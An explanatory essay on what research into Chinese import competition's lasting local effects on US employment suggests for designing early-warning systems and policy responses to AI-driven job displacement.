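# What early-warning systems for AI job loss can learn from research on trade shocks

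## Job displacement, import shocks and what a warning system must do

Job displacement is the loss of a job because the employer closes, moves or cuts the work, rather than because the worker quit or did something wrong. Economists have long studied displacement caused by recessions, mass layoffs and foreign competition. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, governments and researchers have begun to build systems to monitor displacement by artificial intelligence, hoping to reach affected workers while help can still make a difference. The closest well-studied precedent is the China shock, the rapid growth of Chinese imports into the United States from the early 1990s to around 2010, which did most of its harm in a limited number of manufacturing towns. Economists now know a good deal about where that harm fell and how long it lasted, so they can ask what a warning would have needed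 to look like.

### What counts as displacement

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people aged 20 or over as displaced if they lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, because there was too little work, or because the employer abolished their position or shift. The Bureau's *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports 7.4 million displaced workers for 2023 to 2025, up from 6.3 million for 2021 to 2023. About 3.3 million of them had held the job for at least three years. In this longer-serving group, 44% lost their jobs because the position or shift was abolished and 33% because the plant or company closed or moved. An employer that hands a team's work to software will usually abolish positions and stay open, so AI losses should appear mainly as abolished positions. But the categories don't record why the employer wanted fewer people, so a job lost to AI can't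 be distinguished from one lost to a merger.

By January 2026, two-thirds of the longer-serving group had found work again. Of those who had lost a full-time job and found another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% in the previous survey.

Most people who leave a job are not displaced. In June 2026 American workers quit 3.2 million jobs, while employers laid off or discharged 1.8 million people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey July 2026* (2026). A warning system that counted every departure would mostly count quits, which tend to rise when jobs are plentiful.

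Slower hiring is harder to distinguish from displacement, because an employer can shrink its workforce without layoffs if it doesn't replace people who retire or quit. Much of the damage from Chinese imports took this form. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025), in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, attribute 56% of the long-run fall in manufacturing employment to fewer young people entering the industry. Because these people never entered the industry, they had no layoff to report.

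Early evidence on AI shows a similar pattern. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes falling employment among early-career workers in exposed occupations and no such disruption among older ones. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, cite two studies that find slower hiring of young or junior workers. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When the AI cost as much as a human, firms dismissed no one, but unemployment still rose by 9.2 percentage points, entirely through hiring. The figure is not a forecast, but a monitor based only on layoffs would miss the whole rise in such a market.

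A change in tasks is also distinct from displacement, because the worker stays while the content of the job shifts. Surveys that Meng and Chen draw on found that employed Americans spent 4.1 to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and that this saved them 1.4 to 2.2% of their hours. Workers can use the saved time to produce more or to work at a less hurried pace. It becomes displacement only if the savings lead an employer to abolish a position, which can happen some quarters later.

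### The China shock

China began to open its economy in the late 1970s, but its exports took off only after 1992, when Deng Xiaoping renewed the push for market reform and the government created many more zones where foreign companies could build export factories. Export growth sped up after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Autor, Dorn and Hanson calculate in *The China Syndrome* (2013) that Chinese products rose from 0.6% of American spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6% in 2007. The pressure fell on industries that need a lot of labour. By 2007, China supplied more than 40% of US imports of toys, suitcases, die-cut paperboard and rubber or plastic shoes, and more than 30% of imports in another 28 industries, including clothing, textiles, furniture and electrical appliances. China's manufacturing exports had grown more than eight percentage points a year faster than the rest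 of the world's for two decades, but Autor, Dorn and Hanson show in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) that they grew slightly more slowly than the rest of the world's between 2010 and 2018.

Places exposed to import competition lost employment, and many of their workers stayed put. Few economists had expected lasting local damage. According to Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2016) in *The China Shock*, the consensus around 2000 was that workers who lost jobs to imports could readily move to other regions, and that any loss would spread thinly over all low-skilled workers in the country. If furniture factories closed in Hickory, North Carolina, their workers would look for jobs in other industries and cities, and wages would slip a little everywhere, leaving a former furniture worker hardly worse off than a shop assistant in Houston. Older workers would retire, and young people would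 train for something else. All of this depended on people moving, but studies from the 1980s and 1990s had already found that Americans respond slowly and incompletely to a local loss of jobs. Later work found the least movement among people without a degree, who held a large share of factory jobs.

### How to compute a place's trade exposure

To test whether imports caused the damage, researchers needed a number for how hard the shock hit each place. Their unit is the commuting zone, a group of counties within which most people both live and work; the continental United States has 722. The measure that Autor and colleagues use in the 2021 paper takes each industry in turn, multiplies its share of local jobs by the growth of Chinese imports relative to the national market, and adds up the results:

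trade exposure of a place = 100 × Σ (industry's jobs in the place ÷ all jobs in the place) × (growth in Chinese imports of its products ÷ size of the US market for them)

The sum covers all industries. The job shares and market size both use starting-year values. Market size is American factories' shipments plus imports minus exports.

If Americans buy $100 billion of furniture in the starting year and annual furniture imports from China then grow by $20 billion, the import share rises by 20 points. A town with 30% of its jobs in furniture and no other exposed industry then has an exposure of 0.30 × 20 = 6 points. This is an extreme case. Between 2000 and 2012, average exposure rose by about 0.9 points per decade, and exposure in the most exposed tenth of commuting zones ranged from 1.81 to 6.10.

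A second town might also have 30% of its jobs in factories, but in an industry where the import share rose by only one point. Its exposure would be 0.3. Most of the variation in exposure comes from differences in which goods local factories made. The overall weight of manufacturing in a place explains only about a quarter of it, according to Autor and colleagues in 2013.

The measure ranks places against each other, so a study based on it can find that heavily exposed towns did worse than lightly exposed ones, but cannot by itself show how many jobs the country lost. It also depends on work being clustered. In the MIT News interview *Q&A*, David Autor contrasted furniture with administrative support, which office computing has reduced over decades in businesses that stayed open. No town ever specialized in administrative support, so no town's exposure would have stood out.

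Raw import figures also can't establish cause, because American furniture imports can rise when Chinese factories become better and cheaper or when Americans buy more furniture from everyone. In a housing boom, for instance, imports and local furniture jobs might rise together, and a simple comparison would make Chinese competition look harmless. Researchers therefore look at how much the same Chinese industries sold to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. An American housing boom has little effect on Spanish imports of Chinese sofas. If sales of Chinese furniture surge in all these countries at once, the cause is probably in China, and researchers use only the part of the American increase that this common surge predicts, a method economists call instrumental variables. The method would mislead if demand for the same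 goods had jumped across the rich world at the same time. Autor and colleagues got similar results with other approaches that rely on weaker assumptions.

### Four tests for a warning

An exposure score computed years after job losses helps historians, but it comes too late to serve as a warning. *Early warning system*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines such a system as a chain that runs from monitoring and forecasting through communication to preparation, meant to let people act before a hazard strikes. Applied to job loss, this definition gives four tests: how much lead time the signal provides, how many real cases it misses, how often it raises a false alarm, and whether anyone can act on it.

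Lead time is the interval between a warning and the harm it warns of, and how much is enough depends on the response. In *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, Drehmann and Juselius (2013) argue for judging an indicator by the decision a policymaker has to make with it. In their earlier draft, *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (2012), they call for a signal at least one year ahead, because banks need time to build up capital, data arrive late and officials like to watch a trend before they act. They also set an outer limit of five years, since a warning in the middle of a boom invites ridicule and loses its force. The signal should also hold steady, because officials cannot plan around an indicator that reverses every quarter. The times would differ for displaced workers. Income support can start within weeks of a layoff, whereas a new training course or an effort to bring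 employers to a town takes much longer.

When an indicator shows no change, it may mean that nothing is happening or that the indicator is too coarse to detect it. Meng and Chen examined two comparisons that had found no clear effect of AI on employment and calculated how large an effect the data could not rule out. Their benchmark was the case in which every hour saved by AI turns into less employment. On their scale, that case scores 0.36 in one comparison, and the data were consistent with values up to 0.39, so the benchmark case could not be ruled out. The calculation rests on strong assumptions, including the same response in every occupation, but it is a good reason not to assume that jobs are safe when an indicator shows no effect.

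False alarms occur when other causes produce the same pattern as job loss from AI. Employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations has fallen relative to others since 2022, which looks like an effect of AI, but Meng and Chen report similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, before generative AI existed.

Catching more real cases usually means accepting more false alarms. When the event is rare, even an indicator that seems accurate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 36 of the 722 commuting zones are heading for severe job loss, and that an indicator flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. That makes about 29 correct alarms and 69 false ones, so about seven in ten alarms are wrong.

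Whether such an indicator is worth having depends on how much the response costs and how much damage it prevents. In the model from Drehmann and Juselius, acting pays when the probability of a crisis, times its cost, times the fraction of that cost that action prevents, exceeds the cost of acting. If severe job loss costs a commuting zone $100 million, help costs $10 million, and prompt help prevents 40% of the damage, acting pays when the chance of severe job loss is above 25%. A flagged zone has a chance of about 30%, so the indicator justifies acting even though most of its alarms are false. If help prevents only 20% of the damage, the threshold rises to 50% and the same indicator no longer justifies acting, so making help more effective can make a mediocre indicator worth using.

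The World Meteorological Organization says that a warning system for storms and floods works only when people act on it. The American displacement survey offers a hint that the same is true for jobs. About 45% of longer-serving displaced workers had written notice that their job would end. Within each type of job loss, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found no statistically significant difference in re-employment between those who had notice and those who did not. The comparison is rough, since firms that give notice may differ from those that do not, but it gives little support to the idea that notice alone helps workers find new jobs.

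### Forecasting and detecting

Some systems try to forecast job loss before it happens, and others try to detect it soon after it starts. The case for forecasting is that official statistics come late. The displacement survey, for example, takes place every second January, so a worker who lost a job in January 2024 first appeared in the results published in August 2026, more than two and a half years later. *The Iceberg Index* (2025), which measures how far AI could perform the skills that jobs require, warns that states may spend billions on training for skills that AI has already displaced.

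The China shock shows why forecasting is hard. The trade exposure formula combines local job shares, which were available in 1990, with the growth of Chinese imports, which hardly anyone foresaw. Autor and colleagues note that in June 1989 the Wall Street Journal, predicting which economies would lead and lag over the next 25 years, put China among the laggards and Bangladesh, Thailand and Zimbabwe among the leaders. They think the scepticism about China was reasonable at the time. A forecaster in 1990 could have identified the towns that would suffer if furniture imports surged, but could not have predicted the surge.

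Detecting job losses requires less foresight than predicting them, but it gives less lead time. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) describe the state's tracker as an early, descriptive signal. It counts applications for unemployment insurance, so it registers layoffs only after they happen and misses people who never apply. Such a signal comes too late to warn the first workers laid off, but it may be early enough for the rest. Chinese import competition built up over more than a decade, and Autor and colleagues found in 2021 that factory employment in exposed places kept falling after the imports had levelled off. An official who had spotted the pattern in 2003 would have missed the first closures but still had years to prepare for the later ones.

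## Three views of what the China shock teaches about AI

Researchers disagree about how much of the history of the China shock applies to AI. Some treat it as a precedent and want warnings and help in place before jobs are lost. Others argue that AI threatens the kinds of workers and places that came through the China shock well, so the comparison should be reassuring. A third group doubts that anyone can tell in advance whose work AI will replace, and would rather track who loses a job and help all of them. Few researchers fit entirely into one group, and the groups disagree less than one might expect about what help to offer.

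### A precedent to prepare for

National figures gave little sign of how badly Chinese imports hurt some towns. In Yascha Mounk's March 2026 interview *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal*, Autor says American manufacturing lost about 4 million jobs in seven years, and he attributes an important part of that loss to Chinese competition. Four million is about 2.5% of a workforce of 155 to 160 million. But displaced factory workers in the towns that bore the losses could not simply find work at another factory.

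A good national average can coexist with this kind of damage. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, accepts the parallel between imports and AI and finds it encouraging. He argues that cheap Chinese parts made American manufacturers more productive, and that AI will create more jobs than it removes (Rogelberg, *The gains will be substantial*, 2026). Overall unemployment stayed low after China joined the World Trade Organization, and real value added in manufacturing rose by 50% between 2001 and 2024. Those who see the China shock as a warning can accept all of this. They object that little of the gain reached a laid-off furniture worker in Hickory, and that an official who followed only the national figures had no reason to look there.

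In *AI and Jobs* (2025), the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank, concludes from the China shock that the United States should prepare for AI job losses before they come, because this time nobody can claim that the shock was invisible. It cites warnings, including one from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Stimson wants governments and employers to train people for the jobs that AI will create, and to use some of the productivity gains to keep workers from being left behind, as others were by globalization. It fears that neglecting these workers would feed populism, as happened after the China shock.

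Jacob Leibenluft, a former White House budget official, makes a stronger argument by showing that foresight alone did not help. In *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), he notes that Congress expected some people to lose their jobs because of freer trade and created Trade Adjustment Assistance for them in 1962. Four decades later, the China shock destroyed up to 2 million jobs, while the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year. Leibenluft blames, among other things, a preoccupation with keeping out the wrong applicants. He would rather help too many people than too few. He wants help to start when the risk of displacement becomes high, not on the day of the layoff, and workers in certain high-risk occupations to qualify automatically. He also wants to prevent some of the losses, for instance by removing tax incentives to replace workers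 with machines.

These plans vary in how much they depend on knowing where the losses will fall. Leibenluft concedes that the number, occupations, regions and incomes of displaced workers are all uncertain, and asks for tools that work under a range of scenarios. Standby income support costs little if the shock never comes, since it pays out only after people lose work. Training is riskier, because money spent preparing people for the wrong jobs is wasted.

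### Different workers, different places

The most detailed case against the parallel is *AI versus the China Shock*, published in June 2026 by the Economic Innovation Group, an American policy organization. Adam Ozimek, the group's chief economist, and two colleagues asked whether the workers threatened by AI resemble those who were threatened by Chinese imports.

They measured each worker's exposure to imports by the rise in Chinese imports in that worker's industry between 1991 and 2007, as a share of the industry's output. By this measure, 82% of American workers had no exposure, and another 14% worked in industries where the rise was under 15 percentage points. The remaining 5% or so, about 6 million people, form the comparison group. All worked in manufacturing, where they made up about a third of the workforce. Imports rose by 15 points in tyres, 54 in computers and related equipment,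 70 in toys and sporting goods and 77 in footwear. Most of these workers did not permanently lose their jobs to China, since estimates of total job loss range from 1 to 2 million.

AI has no equivalent of an import figure, so Ozimek and his colleagues used a measure of potential AI exposure that Tyna Eloundou and co-authors published in 2024. Human reviewers and an early version of the language model GPT-4 judged whether AI, with additional software if necessary, could cut the time each task takes by at least half. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that meet this standard. Nobody knows what level of exposure puts a job in danger, so the group tried several cutoffs. Less than 1% of the workforce is in highly exposed jobs if the cutoff is 90% of tasks, compared with 27% if it is half.

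| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | At least half of tasks exposed to AI | At least 90% of tasks exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workforce | about 5% | 27% | under 1% |
| High school diploma or less | about 60% | 17% | a third as common as an advanced degree |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% | three times as common as a high school diploma or less |
| In the best-paid third of all workers | about a third | 43% | nearly two-thirds |

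Part of the education gap exists because Americans in general had stayed in school longer by the 2020s. But the two groups still differ when each is compared with the workforce of its own time. Import-exposed workers were 10.4 percentage points more likely than average to have no more than a high school diploma, while AI-exposed workers are 13.7 to 24.1 points less likely, depending on the cutoff.

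Education and higher pay helped people recover from the China shock. Among workers in import-exposed industries, lasting earnings losses fell mainly on the lowest-paid third, and the best-paid third lost almost nothing. Ozimek explains in Economic Innovation Group's podcast *AI Shock vs the China Shock* (2026) that a displaced professional can usually settle for a slightly worse job, whereas a low-paid worker may have no alternative but unemployment. This fits census data going back to 1940, in which the least educated third of workers has always had higher unemployment than the most educated third, usually at least double.

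The geographical contrast is even larger. The ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had on average 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone, and the next 40 had 3.2 times. For AI, the top ten have only 1.2 times the average. Layoffs and business closures end roughly 30 million American jobs every year, and most of the people who lose them find other jobs. If the losses from imports had been spread evenly across the country and over sixteen years, even 2 million would have added only 125,000 a year to that total, or 0.4%. But when a large share of one town's jobs disappears, local spending falls and shops lay people off too, and the central bank cannot cut interest rates for a single town.

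Ozimek says that Raleigh, North Carolina, and San Jose, California, were among the areas most exposed to Chinese imports but did fine because they had many educated residents who could start businesses and find new uses for workers and capital. He concludes that governments should build up educated populations before a shock, for instance by drawing skilled immigrants to regions that have fallen behind, because he thinks waiting to compensate the losers is too late.

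### Gaps in the reassuring comparison

Percentages obscure how many less-educated workers are exposed to AI, because the exposed group is so large. If 17% of a group that covers 27% of the workforce have no more than a high school diploma, they amount to 4.6% of all workers, or about 7 million people. The import-exposed group contained only about 3.6 million such workers, who adapted worst to the China shock. So on the broad definition, AI threatens about twice as many people with this little education, even though they are a minority of those exposed. Many may keep their jobs, but the higher average education of the exposed group will not help those who don't.

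The evidence that educated workers recover also comes from shocks that mainly affected other workers. Cardiff Garcia, the podcast's host, raised this objection with Ozimek, who replied that educated workers also did better in the Great Recession and in the decline of coal mining. Neither episode made a degree less useful. Autor told Mounk that from the 1980s onwards computers had made professionals more productive while eliminating many office and factory jobs held by people without degrees. Much of the evidence that educated workers recover therefore dates from decades when technology was raising demand for their work. If AI lowers that demand, a degree may protect workers less than it used to.

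Other researchers expect losses to cluster more than Ozimek does. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University, whose index of AI job risk covers 784 occupations, speaks of a "wired belt" as a counterpart to the Rust Belt. *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he puts 9.3 million jobs at risk and says that 14 knowledge-driven metropolitan areas, from San Jose to Boston, face 3.6 times the job loss of traditional manufacturing areas. That ratio and Ozimek's figure of 1.2 measure different things, so they do not directly conflict. Ozimek and his colleagues compare the share of work AI could speed up in each commuting zone with the share in the average zone, while Chakravorti estimates job losses and compares knowledge centres with manufacturing areas.

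Places with similar exposure could also lose jobs at different times. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) projects that by 2027, 78.4% of administrative and clerical occupations and all legal occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area will cross its threshold for moderate risk. A second group of regions, where firms adopt AI more slowly, reaches the same levels only by 2030. The gap comes from the model's adoption curves, and nobody has yet observed it in job losses. If it is real, losses would be concentrated in the early-adopting regions, but a warning system could use their experience to give the other regions two or three years' notice.

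### Does dispersion protect against a fast, large loss?

Ozimek and his colleagues also describe a worst case, in which AI arrives much faster than Chinese imports did and most of the exposed 27% lose their jobs. Replacing someone who works on a laptop might require little more than installing an AI agent, a program that does tasks on its own. They think this case is unlikely because it would require vast amounts of computing hardware. Data centres take time to build and already face political resistance, and prices of information-processing equipment have been rising at the fastest pace since 1959. If it happened anyway, Economic Innovation Group expects rapid economic growth to create demand for other workers, and monetary policy to work better than it could against a local shock.

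The hardware argument is persuasive against the claim that AI will replace tens of millions of people overnight, but much smaller losses could still be severe. The race to build hardware can even cause layoffs. Angelo reports that Meta and Microsoft have cut staff to free up cash for AI infrastructure.

An even spread of exposure offers less protection than the figure of 1.2 suggests, because 1.2 measures only how exposure differs between places, not how high it is everywhere. If the average commuting zone matches the nation and the multiples apply to the share of highly exposed workers, about 29% of workers (5.8 × 5%) were highly exposed in the ten zones hit hardest by imports. On the broad definition of AI exposure, the share in an ordinary zone is 27%. The even spread is reassuring if few exposed workers lose their jobs, but if many do, nearly every place will resemble the places the China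 shock hit hardest.

The speed of job losses matters as much as their number. In a workforce of 160 million, the broad group comes to about 43 million people. If employers cut one in five of this group's jobs, a fraction chosen only for illustration, 8.6 million jobs would be lost. Spread over sixteen years, that would add less than 2% to the usual 30 million job losses a year, which the labour market might well absorb, but over two years it would add about 14%.

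Even that comparison is too optimistic. A laid-off accountant normally finds work because another employer is hiring accountants. If the same software reduces demand for accountants in Denver and Boston at once, both cities have fewer vacancies, and moving between them achieves little. Ozimek says educated workers are resilient partly because they are ready to move, but that protects them much less from a shock to their occupation than from a local one.

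A national slump does give governments stronger tools than a local one, but Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, doubts that interest rates can solve unemployment caused by AI. In her *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel* (2026), she explains that in a productivity boom, unemployment can rise while the economy is already running at full capacity. Cutting rates might then raise inflation without curing the unemployment, and she suggests that education and workforce policy may be better suited to it. Her point limits Ozimek's without refuting it, because lower rates can still replace the spending of people who have lost their pay, though they cannot train those people for new occupations.

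That leaves government spending, which depends on politics. Ozimek expects that fast growth would pay for measures such as wage subsidies and that voters would insist on them, since far smaller disappointments have already produced waves of populism. Chakravorti also thinks displaced knowledge workers would lobby forcefully, because they write well and know how to reach their member of Congress. The precedent is less encouraging, because Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in 2022, after the China shock had shown how much displaced workers could lose.

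### Watching who loses work

Some researchers would put less weight on forecasts of either kind. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* calls exposure scores conjecture, not measurement. A score describes how AI might interact with a job's tasks, but employers decide how to respond. If AI makes a service cheaper and customers buy much more of it, the occupation can grow. Slok gives the example of radiology. AI has automated parts of the work, but the number of active radiologists in the United States has still risen by about 10% in a decade.

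Studies that relate exposure scores to employment have found positive, negative and neutral effects, and most cannot separate AI from other influences on the economy. The scores also vary with the method, and even with the language model that does the rating. The Center accepts that the scores can help target support until better data are available, but wants policymakers to have evidence of what AI actually does at work.

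Several bills in Congress would require someone to attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers AI is likely to displace. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can do either reliably.

If the causes of job loss are so uncertain, help that does not depend on them is appealing. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends unemployment insurance, which already exists in all 50 states and can respond to many kinds of shock. The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights, agrees but wants to repair the system first. Its *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) notes that lawmakers responded to the COVID-19 pandemic by adding a patchwork of new programmes to unemployment insurance instead of reforming it, and warns against adding another layer for AI.

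Fairness also supports this policy. Leibenluft finds it perverse to give generous aid to a well-paid professional displaced by AI but much less to a low-wage worker who loses a job for another reason. He would raise support for all displaced workers and add targeted help only as a supplement. Ozimek disagrees with him about how worrying the China shock should be, but also wants a safety net that doesn't depend on why someone lost a job.

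Relying on outcomes means that help begins after the harm. Unemployment insurance replaces part of a person's pay for a limited time, while some of the damage from imports lasted for decades. It also does little for graduates who cannot find a first job, because they have no lost job to claim for. Even when a programme covers job loss from any cause, someone still has to decide when ordinary benefits are no longer enough, or when a whole town needs help that individual payments cannot provide.

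### Where David Autor stands

Autor's work made the China shock famous, but he does not expect AI to repeat it. On the Possible podcast's *David Autor on AI's impact on jobs, expertise, and labor markets* (2025), in remarks that Rogelberg quoted in May 2026, he said that AI will displace workers but that the displacement "will have a very different texture". Chinese competition was purely bad news for American manufacturers because a rival suddenly charged much less. AI will instead make many firms more productive, and it will affect particular functions across the economy more than particular industries or regions. Financial trouble at a firm is therefore a poor guide to AI job loss, since an employer may cut positions while its profits and sales grow.

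Autor is still concerned despite this difference. In his conversation with Mounk, he stressed that speed matters, because a labour market can accommodate a change of ten percentage points over ten years but has much more trouble if the change comes overnight. He thinks the United States should have slowed the growth of Chinese imports, and that its political system "has learned nothing" from the episode. He also doubts that money can fully make up for a lost career, because people lose status and purpose along with their pay.

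His view of exposure is close to the sceptics'. Ride-hailing apps removed the need to know a city's routes, so many more people could work as drivers, and established taxi drivers faced more competition. In accounting, computers took over much of the bookkeeping, and accountants moved on to planning and forecasting. Both occupations were exposed to technology, but it made drivers' expertise less valuable and accountants' expertise more valuable. A taxi driver who kept driving for less money would not appear in any count of displaced workers.

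### What the evidence has to settle

The disagreement is over five questions. The first is whether lasting local harm requires losses as extremely concentrated as those of the China shock, or whether more evenly spread losses can also leave places poorer for decades. The second is who loses, and in particular whether education protects workers when a shock falls on educated work. The third is whether exposure scores identify the occupations that later shrink. The fourth is whether payroll, hiring and benefit records show losses early enough, and whether anyone can tell the effects of AI from those of a weak economy. The fifth is what help to provide. Most people in the debate favour broad support, but they differ over how much to add for workers or places that AI hits especially hard, and whether that extra help should start before the layoffs do.

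## What import competition did to local economies

Three rounds of economic research, published in 2013, 2021 and 2025, have followed the American places hit by Chinese imports. The first uses data up to 2007, and the other two use data up to 2019. All three found that exposed places lost factory jobs and did not get them back. The latest also found that these places gained so many other jobs after 2010 that their total employment grew faster than elsewhere. Most of those jobs went to people who had not been working there when the imports arrived.

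### Losses up to 2007

In 2013, Autor and colleagues compared changes in manufacturing employment across the 722 commuting zones during the 1990s and from 2000 to 2007. They measured exposure in dollars of additional Chinese imports per local worker, which is similar to the percentage measure described earlier. For each extra $1,000 per worker over a decade, the share of working-age residents with a manufacturing job fell by about 0.6 percentage points. The estimate adjusts for local differences in education, immigration, women's employment, manufacturing's share of employment, and how vulnerable jobs were to automation and offshoring.

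Between 2000 and 2007, a zone more exposed to import competition than three-quarters of all zones lost an extra 4.5% of its manufacturing workers compared with a zone more exposed than only a quarter. Its employment rate fell by an extra 0.8 percentage points, and its average weekly earnings fell by an extra 0.8%. The extra manufacturing job losses equaled about 0.65% of the working-age population. Since the extra fall in overall employment was even larger, other local employers did not make up for the lost factory jobs.

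These towns do not seem to have been declining already. Autor and colleagues found little sign that the places later exposed to Chinese import competition were losing factory jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. In the 1970s, manufacturing employment in those places even did somewhat better than elsewhere.

### Still visible in 2019

In 2013 nobody could tell whether the damage would last after Chinese import growth slowed. That growth levelled off around 2010, so when Autor and colleagues published a study in 2021 using data to 2019, they could observe nine years without much new pressure. They estimated how the rise in each zone's exposure between 2000 and 2012 related to local employment in each later year. If places had recovered, the estimated effect should have faded towards 2019.

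The job losses from import competition persisted. By 2019, import competition had reduced the share of working-age people with a manufacturing job by 1.54 percentage points, or 55% of the actual decline. It had also lowered the overall employment rate by 86% as much. For every seven manufacturing jobs lost, about six more people were out of work, and other local employers made up for only one.

Unemployment figures showed little of this, because they count only people who are looking for a job. Unemployment in exposed places rose more than elsewhere until about 2011, but the difference had nearly vanished by 2017. Employment stayed low because people had left the labour force. Income per head stayed lower too, and extra government payments replaced only about 16% of the income lost from other sources. Most of these payments came through Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve people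 who have retired or cannot work.

The earlier decline of coal mining had similar local effects. Coal employment in the United States fell from about 264,000 in 1979 to 80,000 in 2000. Employment rates and earnings in mining areas stayed low for decades, while population fell only slightly, and not until some 25 years after the decline began. The average effect on the country was far smaller than that of Chinese imports, partly because only 258 commuting zones had any coal jobs to lose. The areas that suffered most in the Great Recession regained much of their lost employment within ten years. Their populations eventually grew faster than those of other places.

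After a recession, many of the same employers start hiring again, but the mines and furniture factories stayed shut. Three episodes are too few to prove that this explains the difference. If it does, AI job losses would resemble the decline of coal more than a recession wherever employers permanently eliminate positions.

### Jobs returned, mostly for newcomers

Local employment figures can't show whether the person who found a job in 2015 is the one who lost a job in 2003. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) links census and tax records to the earnings data that states collect for unemployment insurance. These records cover nearly all private-sector employees in 43 states from 2000 to 2019 and let researchers follow each person from job to job.

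The table compares a commuting zone whose exposure was one standard deviation above average with an average zone. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a zone's exposure and the average. The rows for jobs give the difference per 100 people of working age in 2000, and the last row gives it in percentage points.

| Difference in the change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
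| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 | −1.0 |

In 2010 the exposed zone still had a small deficit in jobs relative to the average zone. Over the next nine years, non-manufacturing jobs grew fast enough to put it ahead, with most of the gain coming after 2014. Manufacturing kept shrinking, and by 2019 the zone had lost about one in seven of its manufacturing workers relative to the average zone.

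The employment rate stayed low because the population also grew. Suppose a town starts with 1,000 working-age residents, of whom 700 have jobs, and a less exposed town nearby doesn't change. If the first town gains 21 jobs but its employment rate falls from 70% to 69%, it now has about 1,045 working-age residents. The number with jobs has risen from 700 to 721, and the number without from 300 to 324.

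The rebound in jobs is less certain than the loss of factory work, which appears in every round of the research. In the 2025 study, the gap in the employment rate is statistically significant in 2010 but not in 2019, so the 2019 gap could be due to chance, although Autor and colleagues' 2021 study still found a deficit in 2019. The two studies also disagree about population. The 2021 study found that exposed places lost immigrants and native-born people aged 25 to 39, whereas the 2025 study found that immigrants arrived and the working-age population grew by 3 to 5%.

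People who were under 18 in 2000 contributed most to the rebound, adding 2.4 jobs outside manufacturing per 100 original working-age residents. Adults who had no recorded job in 2000, many of them immigrants starting their first American job, also contributed. Factory workers who moved into other local work accounted for only about 6% of the growth outside manufacturing.

The new jobs also tended to pay less than manufacturing jobs had. More than half of the gross gains were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. Of the net increase in jobs, 62% paid wages in the bottom third of the national range in 2000, and only 6% paid wages in the top third. In 2000, 46% of manufacturing workers earned wages in the top third.

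Autor and colleagues suggest a possible reason why a town with less to sell to the outside world could create so many jobs. As former factory workers stay in town and age, Social Security and Medicare bring in federal money and pay for local health care. Younger people move in to do that work, and their children need teachers. This explanation fits the growth in the numbers of children and old people, but the study doesn't test it directly.

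### Why the damage lasted

This lasting damage contradicted the old expectation that displaced workers would readily move or find other jobs. In a comment on the 2021 study, Glaeser (2021) calls the lack of local resilience a puzzle. He adds that economists could predict how disruptive a future shock will be if they understood what makes a region susceptible to trade competition. Such a prediction would be almost as useful to a warning system as predicting the shock itself.

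This is partly because many factory towns had few other employers. Hickory and Raleigh were both among the 5% of commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports after 2000. In Hickory, 43% of working-age people had a manufacturing job in 2000 and 16% had a bachelor's degree. In Raleigh, 17% worked in manufacturing and 34% had a degree.

Across the country, the lasting fall in employment was concentrated in zones with relatively few graduates. In those zones, each extra point of exposure lowered the manufacturing employment rate by about 1.7 percentage points by 2019 and the overall rate by about 2.5. For every ten manufacturing jobs lost, roughly four jobs in other sectors also disappeared. In zones with more graduates, the overall employment rate eventually rose with exposure, partly because many people of working age moved away.

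Local shops lose customers, and a closed furniture factory no longer buys plywood and screws from nearby suppliers. Falling house prices reduce property tax revenue. If the town then cuts public services, it becomes less attractive to the employers it needs.

Autor and colleagues found that workers in exposed places became less likely to take a job elsewhere, even though moving away should have relieved some of this pressure. Over the two decades, a zone with exposure one standard deviation above average had 0.3 fewer departures for jobs in other zones per 100 original working-age residents, and 0.6 fewer arrivals from jobs elsewhere. Migration shrank the local workforce slightly because arrivals fell more than departures. College graduates were an exception, moving both in and out more than before.

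The study lists several reasons why people might stay but does not establish which of them are responsible. Some people may be unable to afford a move or unwilling to leave family and friends. Government benefits and cheaper housing may make it easier to stay. The places where a laid-off furniture worker might look for similar work may also have been losing factories. Accountants displaced by AI could face the same obstacle.

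### Brazil and Germany

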